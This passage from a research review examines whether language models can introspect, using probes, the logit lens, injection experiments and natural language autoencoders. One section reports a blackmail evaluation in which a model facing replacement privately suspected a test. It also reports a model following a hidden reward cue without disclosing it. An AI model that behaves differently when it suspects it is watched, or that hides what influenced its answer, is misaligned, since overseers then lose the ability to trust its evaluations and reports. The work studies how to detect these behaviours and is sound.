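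Models can report some things they learned from examples. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options by giving random weights to their attributes. Before any training in self-report, the weights the models reported correlated with the real ones at 0.54 and 0.50. Singh and colleagues point out that reports from models without the preference training did not correlate with these weights, so guessing does not explain the result. But training may have stored a description of the preferences along with the preferences, and the models may have retrieved that description. A weight is also easier to put into words than a procedure, because it only requires saying how much an attribute matters.

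### What ordinary tasks and injection can each show

Ordinary tasks are better at exposing false reports than at confirming true ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the one was informative only because it was wrong. If the model had carried the one, the same explanation would have been accurate but no evidence of introspection, because its training text is full of people explaining addition that way. In concept injection, correct reports are more informative than denials, because the text gives no clue to the concept that Lindsey planted, and a denial can have several causes.

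Only ordinary tasks can show whether a model can describe a procedure it uses, or whether it acts on information that its reports leave out. They also involve states that training produced, so a failure can't be blamed on an unnatural disturbance. But unlike injection, deletion tests and hints change what the model reads, so researchers can't use them to compare trials with identical text.

Researchers could combine the two by altering a natural state without changing the prompt. In the preeclampsia experiment, the researchers altered such a state by suppressing features, and they could also have asked the model which condition it suspected when it chose its question. If the model had named a gallbladder disorder, its report would have depended on its internal state and not only on the symptoms in the prompt. The researchers would have had to stop the suppression before the model began to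 explain itself, because otherwise it might just have made a new diagnosis under the same interference.

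## Information inside the model that its answers leave out

When a model says "no" after an injection, the signal may have died out before the answer, or it may have lasted to the final layers without affecting the answer. The answer and the experimenter's record of the injection are the same in both cases, so researchers have to read the model's activations and compare them with its answer to tell which happened.

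### How probes and the logit lens work

One tool for this is the linear probe. To find out whether a layer carries a trace of an injection, researchers run the model many times with and without one, record the activation vector x at that layer on each run, and label it "injected" or "sham". The probe computes

score = w·x + b

and classifies the run as injected if the score is above zero. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the classifications match the labels as closely as possible.

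A probe's accuracy on its training runs means little. In a model with 7 billion weights, each vector contains several thousand numbers, so a probe trained on a few hundred runs can nearly always fit them, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on runs held out from training. They can also shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and see how high its held-out accuracy gets by chance.

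The logit lens, which Hahami and colleagues used on Llama, needs no training. To score the possible next tokens, a model rescales the last layer's vector and multiplies it by a matrix W. The logit lens applies the same two steps to the vector h from a middle layer:

scores = W · norm(h).

If the highest-scoring token is "yes" at layer 50 and "no" at the last layer, later layers reversed the answer. The lens can show only what a vector expresses as a next word, whereas a probe can find a property that no single word expresses. Neither method alone shows whether the model uses the information researchers find.

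### Alterations that models did not report

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, compared reports with probes in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights, using more than 78,000 measurements. Each trial began with a question from an ordinary benchmark, such as an arithmetic problem. While the model read it, Ferrara altered the activations, mostly at layer 16, for example by rescaling them or setting them to zero. The model then had to say whether its computation had changed and how sure it was. Ferrara also asked it where the change was, what kind of thing had changed and what the change had removed.

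The design included two controls besides sham trials. The first was a random alteration, adjusted to disturb the model's output as much as the targeted one did, so that a model that detected only general damage would report both equally often. The second was a separate, unaltered copy of the model, much like the outsider in Song and colleagues' definition. It received only the visible text and answered the same questions about the altered model.

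Across 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials, the reports did not even distinguish the two, with an AUROC of about 0.5007 (chance is 0.5). An effect could still have gone undetected, but Ferrara calculated that it would have to be smaller than 0.15 percentage points of AUROC.

All of these pairs come from two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B. The comparison of all eight models has only 508 pairs, with two questions from each benchmark. Its pooled result is also at chance, but individual models' d′ scores range from −0.43 to 0.53, as expected with so few trials. In another set of trials, on three models, Ferrara varied the layer and component being altered and again found nothing. The evidence is therefore strong for two or three models and weak for the rest.

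Probes did better. Ferrara trained one probe each for Qwen and Mistral on 144 activation vectors from layer 16 and tested it on another 48. The Qwen probe classified 46 of the 48 correctly (95.8%), and the Mistral probe classified 36 (75.0%). When Ferrara shuffled the labels and retrained each probe 200 times, about 95% of the retrained probes scored 62.5% or less. The trace was clearer in later layers. New probes at layers 20 and 24 classified every held-out vector correctly in both models, as did one at layer 31 of Mistral's 32 layers.

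Ferrara concludes that the failure lies on the path from the internal state to the report. A researcher could read the information inside the model almost up to the point where the model wrote its answer. It is less clear that the model itself had access to the information, because the experiment does not show that any later layer used it.

#### A fixed answer with a varying confidence

Much of the null result comes from models that gave the same answer whether the trial was altered or sham. In the eight-model comparison, Qwen2.5-7B reported no change on all 94 altered trials and all 96 sham trials with a readable answer. Mistral reported a change on 94.9% of altered trials and 89.5% of sham trials. A constant answer has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, regardless of how much information the model contains.

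Qwen's stated confidence did vary, averaging 0.62 on altered trials and 0.86 on sham trials. Confidence alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% confidence interval 0.572 to 0.723). So the alteration affected the confidence Qwen reported but not the other part of its report. The finding needs some caution because Qwen had the strongest result of the eight models and Ferrara did not correct for choosing it. A disturbance that made the model less sure of everything would also produce this pattern, even if the model represented nothing about having been altered.

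Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen on 800 examples to report one kind of alteration. The copy correctly reported all 100 alterations in a test on directions it had not seen in training, and gave no false alarms on 100 sham trials. This shows that the scoring method can register correct reports and that a model of this size can learn to give them, but not that the original Qwen already had this ability but wasn't using it.

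#### How far the null result reaches

Ferrara only partly achieved several of the controls. The random alteration matched the targeted one's effect on the output for Qwen, but for Mistral it was about 40% more disruptive, and for the other six models Ferrara controlled only its size. Ferrara planned to use the best of three readers as the text-only observer, but the reported results use only the weakest. A condition meant to test delayed reports withheld the earlier text without adding a delay, and trials that invited spontaneous remarks produced no usable pairs. Ferrara also could not score the question about what the alteration had removed, because the alterations did not correspond to named concepts.

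These gaps do little to weaken the null result. The random alteration and the observer are controls for checking whether an apparent success has another explanation, and the reports showed no apparent success. Unreadable answers are a more serious problem, because two of the eight models gave no usable answer on most trials.

The study cannot show whether reports are better or worse on biology. None of its twelve benchmarks is a biology test. GPQA and the general-knowledge sets MMLU and MMLU-Pro include some biology, but Ferrara gives no separate results for it. The benchmark questions also served only as context for the alteration, and the model never had to explain how it had answered them.

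Ferrara's null result seems to conflict with the finding by Fornasiere and colleagues that most of their open models could detect when noise or dropout had disturbed a sentence. But that study disturbed every layer and asked about a particular sentence, while Ferrara usually altered one layer and asked about the model's computation in general. The null result therefore applies to Ferrara's alterations and questions, not to open models as a whole.

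### A signal that fades before the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of injections in the model's probability of answering "yes", regardless of which answer it printed. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers.

Unlike Lindsey, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ended the injection before asking the model about it. They injected the vector for one of nine concepts at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first message and a fixed reply, then removed it. In a second message, they asked whether the model detected an injected thought. As a transformer reads text, it keeps a key-value cache of what attention will need later. By the second message, only this cache held any trace of the injection, and the fixed text contained no clue to it.

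Given only a plain description of the experiment, the model's probability of answering "yes" averaged 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how attention makes earlier internal states available to later processing and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. If these probabilities are treated as false-alarm and hit rates, d′, which measures how well the answers distinguish the two cases, was about 0.1 without the document and about 2.2 with it. The document therefore did more than make the model more likely to say "yes" in general.

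The logit lens showed a stronger signal inside the model than in its answers. Injected and uninjected trials began to differ at around layer 48, several layers after the last layer injected. The gap was widest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%, and it shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. The pattern was similar under different prompts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test what causes the late drop, although other research suggests that some circuits suppress such reports.

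#### Which prompts helped

The document helped, but the model did not need an accurate account of the mechanism. The researchers tried 24 combinations of question and background text and scored each by averaging its accuracy on injected and uninjected trials, so a model that always says no gets 50%. The accurate description with the explanatory document scored 70%. With the same document, the score was 84% when the researchers falsely told the model that they had retrained its weights. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" scored 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text of the same length.

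The vague question is also easier, because a model whose processing is dominated by the concept of cats could truthfully call that concept salient without detecting any interference. Even so, the range of scores shows that results from a single prompt can be badly misleading about a model. The document's effect also varied between models. It lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% with it. In all three models, the signal weakened in the final layers.

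#### Was it detection?

The injection might have pushed the model towards "yes" whatever the question. It changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on control questions with obvious answers, but near-certain answers barely move, which is also Sridharan's objection to a similar check by Lindsey. A better comparison is with questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injection shifted those answers by up to 25.8 percentage points, and in several conditions by more than it shifted the answer about injected thoughts. So part of the effect is probably that injection unsettles uncertain answers in general. But random noise of the same size as the concept vectors had almost no effect, so not every disturbance does this.

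A general push less easily explains which concept the model chooses. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues listed the nine concepts in a shuffled order and asked the model for the number of the injected one. They scored the answers by mutual information, the number of bits an answer reveals about the true concept. Guessing gives 0 bits, and perfect identification gives log₂ 9, or about 3.17. The score was 0.61 bits without the document, 1.05 with it, and 1.66 under the best of the 24 prompts. With that prompt, layer 62 almost always favoured the right number for "programming" but never for "cats" or "bread".

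Lederman and Mahowald object that such readings show only that an injected vector still has effects, not that the model recognizes them. In the November 2026 version of their study, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and add that identification was best under a prompt where detection was at chance. They claim that the model can report an intervention on its activations, but not that it monitors its own states.

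### Ratings that disturb what they measure

Injected concepts are artificial, and a yes-or-no answer is a crude measure. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell (2026) instead asked for numerical ratings of states that developed during ordinary conversation. A Llama model with 3 billion weights held 40 ten-turn conversations on topics such as meal planning, with another model playing the user. After each turn, Martorell used a separate query to have the model rate how happy it was from 0 to 9. Other queries covered its interest, focus and impulsivity.

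For each of these, Martorell found a direction in the activations that separated contrasting responses, such as sad and happy ones. The probe score was the model's average position along that direction over its latest reply. These probes measure a model's tone at least as much as any feeling, and Martorell takes no position on whether models have experiences.

The printed ratings were nearly useless, because the model gave the same one or few digits almost every time. The probabilities behind them were more informative. If P(i) is the probability of digit i, the expected rating is

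E = Σ i · P(i).

A model that gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40% has an expected rating of 7.4. If those probabilities shift to 90% and 10%, the expected rating falls to 7.1, although the model still prints 7. In the first version of the study, the expected ratings correlated with the probe scores from before the question, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction moved the ratings as expected, and for some concepts the ratings matched the probe scores more closely in a larger model. Martorell concluded that numeric self-reports were a viable way to track a model's internal states.

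In the latest version, Martorell and Bianchi reach a much more cautious conclusion. They compared the probe scores before and after the question in eight models with 1 to 27 billion weights. Asking for a rating shifted the probed state by about 3.1 standard deviations. The ratings mostly matched the state after the question and did not reliably track the state before it, which is the one a researcher would want to measure. The later score may also partly measure the rating itself, because the researchers took it from the same processing that produced the rating.

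The ratings were also not specific to the state being rated. In six of seven models, a rating was on average less closely related to its own probe than to the strongest of the other three. This is a demanding test, since picking the strongest of three favours the others. But the models' ratings of themselves were also associated with their ratings of the user, at 0.27 to 0.38, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for their ratings of "the assistant" in the third person. A general impression of the conversation could produce much of this pattern. Larger models distinguished themselves from the user somewhat better, but their ratings did not track the earlier state more closely.

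In both versions, changing the state changed the rating, which is the causal link that Comșa and Shanahan's definition requires. The latest version shows that this link is not enough to make a report a good measurement. Martorell and Bianchi advise against using a self-report to measure a state unless researchers have shown that the report tracks the state as it was before the question.

### Turning activations into text

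A probe finds only the property that researchers train it to find, and the logit lens returns only single words. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that describes an activation in a few short passages of English without being told what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h in place of a word and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction ĥ is close to the original, and the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

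FVE = 1 − E|h − ĥ|² / E|h − h̄|²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward does not require the description to be readable or true. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalized the verbalizer for departing too far from what it had learned.

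#### Unstated suspicions of being tested

Developers test models for dangerous behaviour before release, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than in ordinary use. In one such test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, it declined to blackmail the engineer and did not mention that the scenario might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

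To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of them referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Of 50 coding sessions from real use, 2 counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate in ordinary use could be as high as about 14%, so rates only slightly above 5% on evaluations may not differ from it.

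The researchers could not directly check what the model believed, so they tested whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they pushed the activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same. They present it as a way to compare conditions, not as an estimate of how strongly a model suspects a test. The measure also misses some cases. On the blackmail evaluation, the model's own words revealed awareness of being tested more often than the descriptions did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

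Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that these checks show that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use. But they argue that the state need not be a belief about being tested, since a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. They object more broadly that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does, and that training rewards only identification.

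This is a good argument against reading the descriptions as testimony, but they can still be informative. In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers edited a description to say that even numbers were penalized, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when they added a random vector. The information in the description was therefore connected to the choice, whether or not it should be called a "belief".

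#### What the descriptions add and what they miss

In one experiment, the verbalizer's answers depended on more than the text that the model was reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested verbalizers on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Three versions of one model, each with a different secret word, read identical text, and the verbalizer gave a different answer for each.

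Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared the descriptions with a model's own reports on more ordinary material. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of 32 wordings of the prompt, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Such facts help a model predict the next word, so it may represent them without being able to state them. The verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, might also have learned in training to draw inferences that Qwen did not. Claude Opus 4.8 judged all three much better from the text alone, so the information could be recovered without access to Qwen's activations.

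The descriptions often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme of a text rather than specifics, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Longer training did not reduce the rate of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing made the claims more accurate by briefly rewarding true ones at the end of training, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague. They found that some useful information disappeared from the descriptions late in training even as reconstruction continued to improve, which supports Šekrst and Geld's objection.

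The descriptions can also omit a cause that a probe can detect. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then reran them without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's role from the activation. The autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a reader could infer little about its role from them. Neither the logit lens nor an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, matched the probe. A description that leaves out an influence is therefore weak evidence that the influence was absent.

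## What a successful probe does and does not show

Probes have repeatedly recovered information that a model left out of its answers. Concluding from this that the model had access to the information and merely failed to report it conflates several claims. Information is *present* if the activations vary with the state in question, and *readable* if an outsider can recover the state from them. The model *uses* the information if its later processing relies on it for some task, and *reports* it if its answer describes the state.

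A probe that scores above chance on held-out trials shows that information is present and readable, but not what the rest of the model does with it. For example, Ferrara separated altered from sham trials in Qwen2.5-7B using a classifier that Ferrara had trained on labelled examples and that is not part of the model. The logit lens readings of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues come a little closer to showing that the model uses the information, because the lens applies the model's own final step, though at a layer where the model does not apply it.

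### An altered sentence among nine

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with the model's answer on the same trials, at several points in training. The study uses Olmo 3, whose developers have published copies saved throughout training, starting with the untrained network and its random weights. The main results are for the version with 32 billion weights and 64 layers.

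Each prompt listed nine short numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." It explained that one or more might be altered in the model's internal processing and asked which one was. The prompt broke off just before the number, and the researchers took whichever digit from 1 to 9 the model scored highest, so guessing would succeed 11.1% of the time. They altered every token t in the words of one sentence at a chosen layer:

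hₜ ← hₜ + α · r · v.

Here v is a direction of length 1, r is the median length of the residual stream vectors for the nine sentences at that layer, and α is the strength. At α = 4, the added vector is four times as long as a typical vector at that layer. Half of the passages used concept vectors and half used random directions. The researchers altered each of the nine sentences in turn, so nothing in the wording indicated the answer.

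The probe was a linear classifier with nine possible outputs. It read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, usually at layer 24. The researchers had not altered that token, so any information about the location must have travelled there through attention. They trained each probe on 288 labelled trials and tested it on passages that were not in the training data.

With the injection at layer 0 and a strength of 4, the probe reached 98.3% accuracy after the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. In the released base model, which has had no post-training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The probe could therefore read the information long before it appeared in the model's answers.

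After 8.4 billion tokens, the model had completed only the first 1,000 of 656,000 steps in the main stage of training and may not have been able to answer any question about a numbered list. That could explain the early gap without a failure specific to report. Asking it an ordinary question about the same sentences, such as which one mentions a dog, would help settle this. The comparison also favours the probe, which had 288 labelled examples, while the model had none.

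The gap between the probe's accuracy and the released model's own accuracy depends heavily on the injection layer. When Rubin and colleagues moved the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 and kept everything else the same, the model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%, while the probe's fell only to 83.1%. A researcher who had tried only layer 6 would have concluded that this model is poor at reporting locations. The 89.6% is a favourable figure, because Rubin and colleagues looked at the whole range of settings and chose layer 0 and a strength of 4, where the model answered best.

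### A readable trace in a network that has learned nothing

In the untrained copy of Olmo, the probe identified the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% with shuffled labels. Attention mixes vectors from earlier positions into later ones even when its weights are random, so the mixture at the last token differs slightly depending on which sentence contained the large extra vector. A classifier can learn some of those differences from several hundred labelled examples.

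A second experiment removed the question and the instructions. Rubin and colleagues built three new random networks, added random directions at layer 6 and trained probes on tokens after the list. At a strength of 8, the probes were right 31.5% of the time immediately after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later, compared with 11.5% and 10.9% without an injection. When the researchers blocked attention from the altered sentence to later tokens, the trace of the injection disappeared, which confirms that the probes had detected a real effect of it.

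A state can be readable by a probe without being accessed by the network. The location of a disturbance can be read from an untrained network's activations, but such a network performs no task and contains nothing that can use the location. Because inferring access from readability gives the wrong answer here, the inference cannot be trusted for a trained model, where researchers do not yet know whether the state is accessed.

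Training did make a difference, as the gap between 37% and 99% suggests. At a strength of 1, the probe's accuracy rose from 18.3% in the untrained copy to 76.9% after 8.4 billion tokens. But a model must learn to carry information between positions to predict text at all, and a clearer trace of the injection could be a by-product of that learning. Rubin and colleagues also warn that scaling the injection to the typical length of a vector does not guarantee that it disrupts every copy equally.

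An injection also changes the later values in an untrained network, including its scores for the next token, so having an effect is not enough to count as "use". A model uses the location only if the effect contributes to something the model can do, such as naming the sentence or giving it less weight in an answer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) lists probing among several methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis, without correction for multiple comparisons, picked out brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The salmon's result was a statistical accident, whereas the untrained networks did contain the location. Better statistics would have prevented the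 salmon error, but they would not stop someone from calling a real trace "access".

Rubin and colleagues also conclude that if a simple classifier can read the location so easily, a model that names the altered sentence may only be picking up easily accessible information. That would be a genuine report about an internal event, but it gives little reason to expect the same model to explain how it reached a diagnosis. They do not claim that their results rule out introspection.

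### Correct reports that bypass the state

Even when the probe and the report agree, the report may not draw on the signal that the probe reads. Morris and Plunkett (2025) named the general problem causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Researchers test whether a report depends on a state by changing the state and checking whether the report changes with it. Causal bypassing occurs when the intervention produces a correct report by a route that does not pass through the state.

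Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to make risky choices, and it then describes itself as a risk-taker. The self-description may depend on the tendency that training created, or training may have changed the choices and the self-description separately. Betley and colleagues, who ran an experiment of this kind, raised the second possibility themselves. The difference matters in unfamiliar situations, where a report that depends on the model's current state is more likely to stay accurate than a stored self-description.

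Morris and Plunkett at first thought the problem clearly did not affect one experiment, in which Lindsey asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A vector for capital letters is unrelated to the idea of injection, so they saw no direct way for it to produce a "yes". It could directly lead the model to name the concept, though, because it makes the word more likely. In a comment on the post, Shiller objected that a model might say "yes" only to create an opening for the concept, just as a playwright who had bet $1,000 on working the word "aardvark" into a scene about brain stimulation might have the patient report seeing one. Morris and Plunkett amended the post to allow for this, and the objection prompted Lindsey to rerun the experiment with the model permitted to talk about any concept.

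No intervention is guaranteed to change only one state, so Morris and Plunkett conclude that researchers must judge how plausible a bypass is in each experiment. Researchers must make the same judgement when they use a probe, because an injection may leave one trace that the probe detects and a different one that affects the answer.

High agreement between the probe and the model's answers does not help decide this. In the released Olmo model, the probe was wrong on 0.9% of trials and the model on 10.4%. Even if they were never wrong on the same trial, they would agree on 88.7% of trials, because both are usually correct. Shared errors would be more informative, since the probe and the model should tend to be wrong on the same trials if they rely on the same signal. But the probe made only about 10 errors in 1,080 trials, and Rubin and colleagues kept only overall accuracies for this comparison,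 not individual predictions.

Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional training reduces causal bypass in in-context introspection*, provide evidence that the problem occurs in practice. According to Rubin and colleagues' summary of that work, models reported an internal signal accurately while relying on other information correlated with it, and training on interventions reduced this dependence. That makes sense because an intervention can break the correlation. If researchers change the signal but not the correlated information, a model that relies on that information gives wrong answers, which training can correct.

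#### Matching words and behaviour

The same doubt applies when a report agrees with what a model does. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked for activation directions in four open models that would change how much risk the models took, or how much they reported taking on questionnaires. Directions built from personality descriptions had more effect than a random direction in 31 of 40 tests on the questionnaires, but in none of 40 on the risk-taking tasks. Directions built from the models' own choices affected behaviour in all 16 tests but left questionnaire answers within the range produced by random directions.

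The researchers then added one direction of each kind, and the reported and actual levels of risk moved together in 91% of cases. When they reversed the direction that affected the reports, one level rose while the other fell in 77.4% of cases. The match in the first test came from two largely separate interventions that happened to point the same way, but an observer who saw only that test might have thought the reports were based on the models' own tendencies.

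*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) offers a way to check for a common source. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products on behalf of 100 invented characters, each with hidden weights on five attributes such as noise and price. Early in training, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported correlated at 0.25 with the ones its choices implied. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to report anything.

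They then trained small add-on sets of weights, called adapters, on top of both the early and the late version, each for a single new character. For each adapter, they estimated how much every component contributed to the choices and to the reports, and compared the two sets of estimates by cosine similarity. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the 32 accurate reporters and 0.08 for the 32 inaccurate ones. This supports the view that accurate reports drew on some of the same components as the choices. However, a similarity of 0.34 means much of the processing was not shared, and a difference between averages is not enough to judge a single model. The preferences are also stored in the weights, so the result may not apply to a temporary state such as an injected concept.

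### Why a failed probe does not show absence

A linear probe can miss information that a model encodes nonlinearly. Suppose a vector has some property whenever its two numbers have the same sign, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the property but (1, −1) and (−1, 1) do not. A linear probe gives the vector (x₁, x₂) the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Whatever the weights, the scores of the first pair add up to 2b, and so do the scores of the second pair. The first pair therefore cannot both score above zero while the second pair both score below it, and more training examples would not change this. A transformer layer could compute the property easily because it is not limited to weighted sums.

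A probe may also miss information because it reads the wrong token or layer. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens and asked three open models to name the position, or to answer "none" if there was no injection. At the last token of the prompt, the activations for different injection positions largely overlapped until one layer (layer 17 in Llama 3.1 8B), where they separated into distinct groups. A probe at that token one layer earlier would have found much less, although the information was already present at the token just after the injected one. A few attention heads copied it from there to the last token.

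A probe trained on one kind of text can also fail on another. Rubin and colleagues took probes trained on the random networks and applied them to new sentences. Accuracy was between 20.6% and 28.9% with numbered sentences and between 11.1% and 12.2% without the labels. A newly trained probe might still have found the location, so the low accuracy does not show that the location had become unreadable. A null result applies only to the layer, token, type of classifier and kind of text tested.

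### Controls on the probe

Training a probe on shuffled labels tests whether its score could come from chance patterns or from mistakes in how researchers split the data. Rubin and colleagues' probes scored about 10% to 12% with shuffled labels, close to guessing, so overfitting does not explain the 37.2% score in the untrained copy.

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, address a different worry, that the probe does the work itself. Researchers give each word an arbitrary label, keep it fixed throughout the data and train the probe to predict it. These labels mean nothing, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference

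selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A powerful probe may score highly on both the real task and the control task, and its accuracy on the real task then reveals little about how the model organizes the information. High selectivity, meaning much higher accuracy on the real task than on the control task, is better evidence, but it still shows only that a probe can read the information from the model's activations.

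Trials with no injection can expose problems that neither of these controls reveals. Rubin and colleagues assigned a "target" sentence on such trials and trained probes to find it, which should be impossible. In the random networks, the probes scored close to chance. In the trained Olmo model, when the prompt contained no question, the probes were right on 77 of 540 trials immediately after the list, compared with 60 expected from guessing. The researchers calculated that a score this high would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time, and they could not find the cause. With an injection at a strength of 4, the trained model's probe scored 53.0% immediately after the list, far above the score without an injection, but 256 tokens later it scored 14.8%, about the same as with no injection. They therefore drew no conclusion about whether training strengthens or weakens the trace when nobody asks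 about it.

### Changing the signal to see whether the report follows

These controls all concern the probe's reading. To find out whether a report depends on a signal, researchers have to change the signal. Zou and colleagues did this in three models by redirecting the one or two attention heads that fetch the injection's position. Without this change, the models named the right position on 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers injected a concept at one position and directed these heads to another, the second position became the most common answer in all three models, though less consistently in Gemma. The text and the injection's position had not changed, so the answer must have depended on what those heads carried.

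*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the opposite result from a similar test. Other researchers had found a direction in open models that separates sentences about pain from matched sentences about fear, sadness and harmless sensations. Ferrara added this "pain direction" while models worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed and offered five answers, including pain, sadness and nothing. The model chose pain in none of 2,880 trials across two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, one of which had an adapter that removes the trained habit of denying feelings.

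At the point where the report began, linear probes separated pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy in every model. The injection had also changed the wording of the models' earlier answers, so Ferrara trained probes on activations from the same text with no injection. These reached only 58% to 77%. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe at the last layer still identified the condition with 99.5% accuracy. Yet when Ferrara strengthened this signal by adding the pain direction at the token where the report begins, trying seven layers and two strengths, Llama named pain in at most 5 of 60 trials and Qwen2.5-7B in at most 1.

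The state did affect what the models chose. When Qwen2.5-32B had to delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it chose deletion 80% to 83% of the time with the pain direction, compared with 16% to 29% with the sadness direction. Ferrara had scaled both directions to the same length, so a general disturbance would not explain such a large difference.

"Pain" may be a poor label for the direction's effect. In Llama, the direction produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but never a word for physical pain, so a model that detected the effect might reasonably have picked "sadness" from the list. But a poor label can't explain why Qwen2.5-32B, without the adapter, reported no change in all 17,640 of its reports.

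Even a report that follows the signal needs a further check. When Ferrara kept the strongest pain direction switched on during the report, Llama named pain 37.8% of the time. It named pain about as often (38.3%) when asked about the tone of a neutral passage by someone else. The direction affected everything Llama wrote about emotion, so the reports were no evidence that it had recognized its own state. Martorell and Bianchi's ratings also call for caution, because they changed when the researchers steered the state but did not track what the state had been before the question.

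### The combinations that experiments have found

In the table below, "reported" means that the model's answer describes the state, whether or not the state caused the answer. This is separate from whether an outsider can read the state, which depends on the outsider's tools as well as the model.

| Present | Used | Reported | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The position of an injection: redirecting a few attention heads changed the position that models named (Zou and colleagues) |
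| Yes | Yes | No | The pain direction in Qwen2.5-32B: it changed the model's choices, but the model never named it (Ferrara) |
| Yes | No | No | The altered sentence in an untrained copy of Olmo (Rubin and colleagues) |
| Yes | No | Yes | Not clearly observed; the closest case is Tang and colleagues' accurate reports based on correlated information |
| No | No | Yes | An injected thought about apples, which Qwen3-235B often claimed when the injected concept was something else (Lederman and Mahowald) |
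| No | No | No | Trials without an injection on which models correctly answered "none" (Zou and colleagues) |
| No | Yes | Either | Impossible, since a model cannot use information it does not contain |

The fourth row is hard to fill because nobody can test every use a model might make of a signal. Tang and colleagues' result concerns what the reports relied on, and the model could still have used the signal for something else. For the same reason, it would be risky to say "not used" of a trained network, though it is safe to say of the untrained one. Ferrara's earlier alterations of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral belong in either the second or the third row, but we can't tell which from the probes.

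### Whether two categories are enough

Someone who prefers the simple division into access and report can reasonably answer that access means later processing can use the information, so a state that is readable but unused was never accessed. On this view, the probe only helps locate the failure. If it can read a signal at the last token in layer 24 but the answer omits it, researchers know that the information got at least that far and can look for the fault in later layers.

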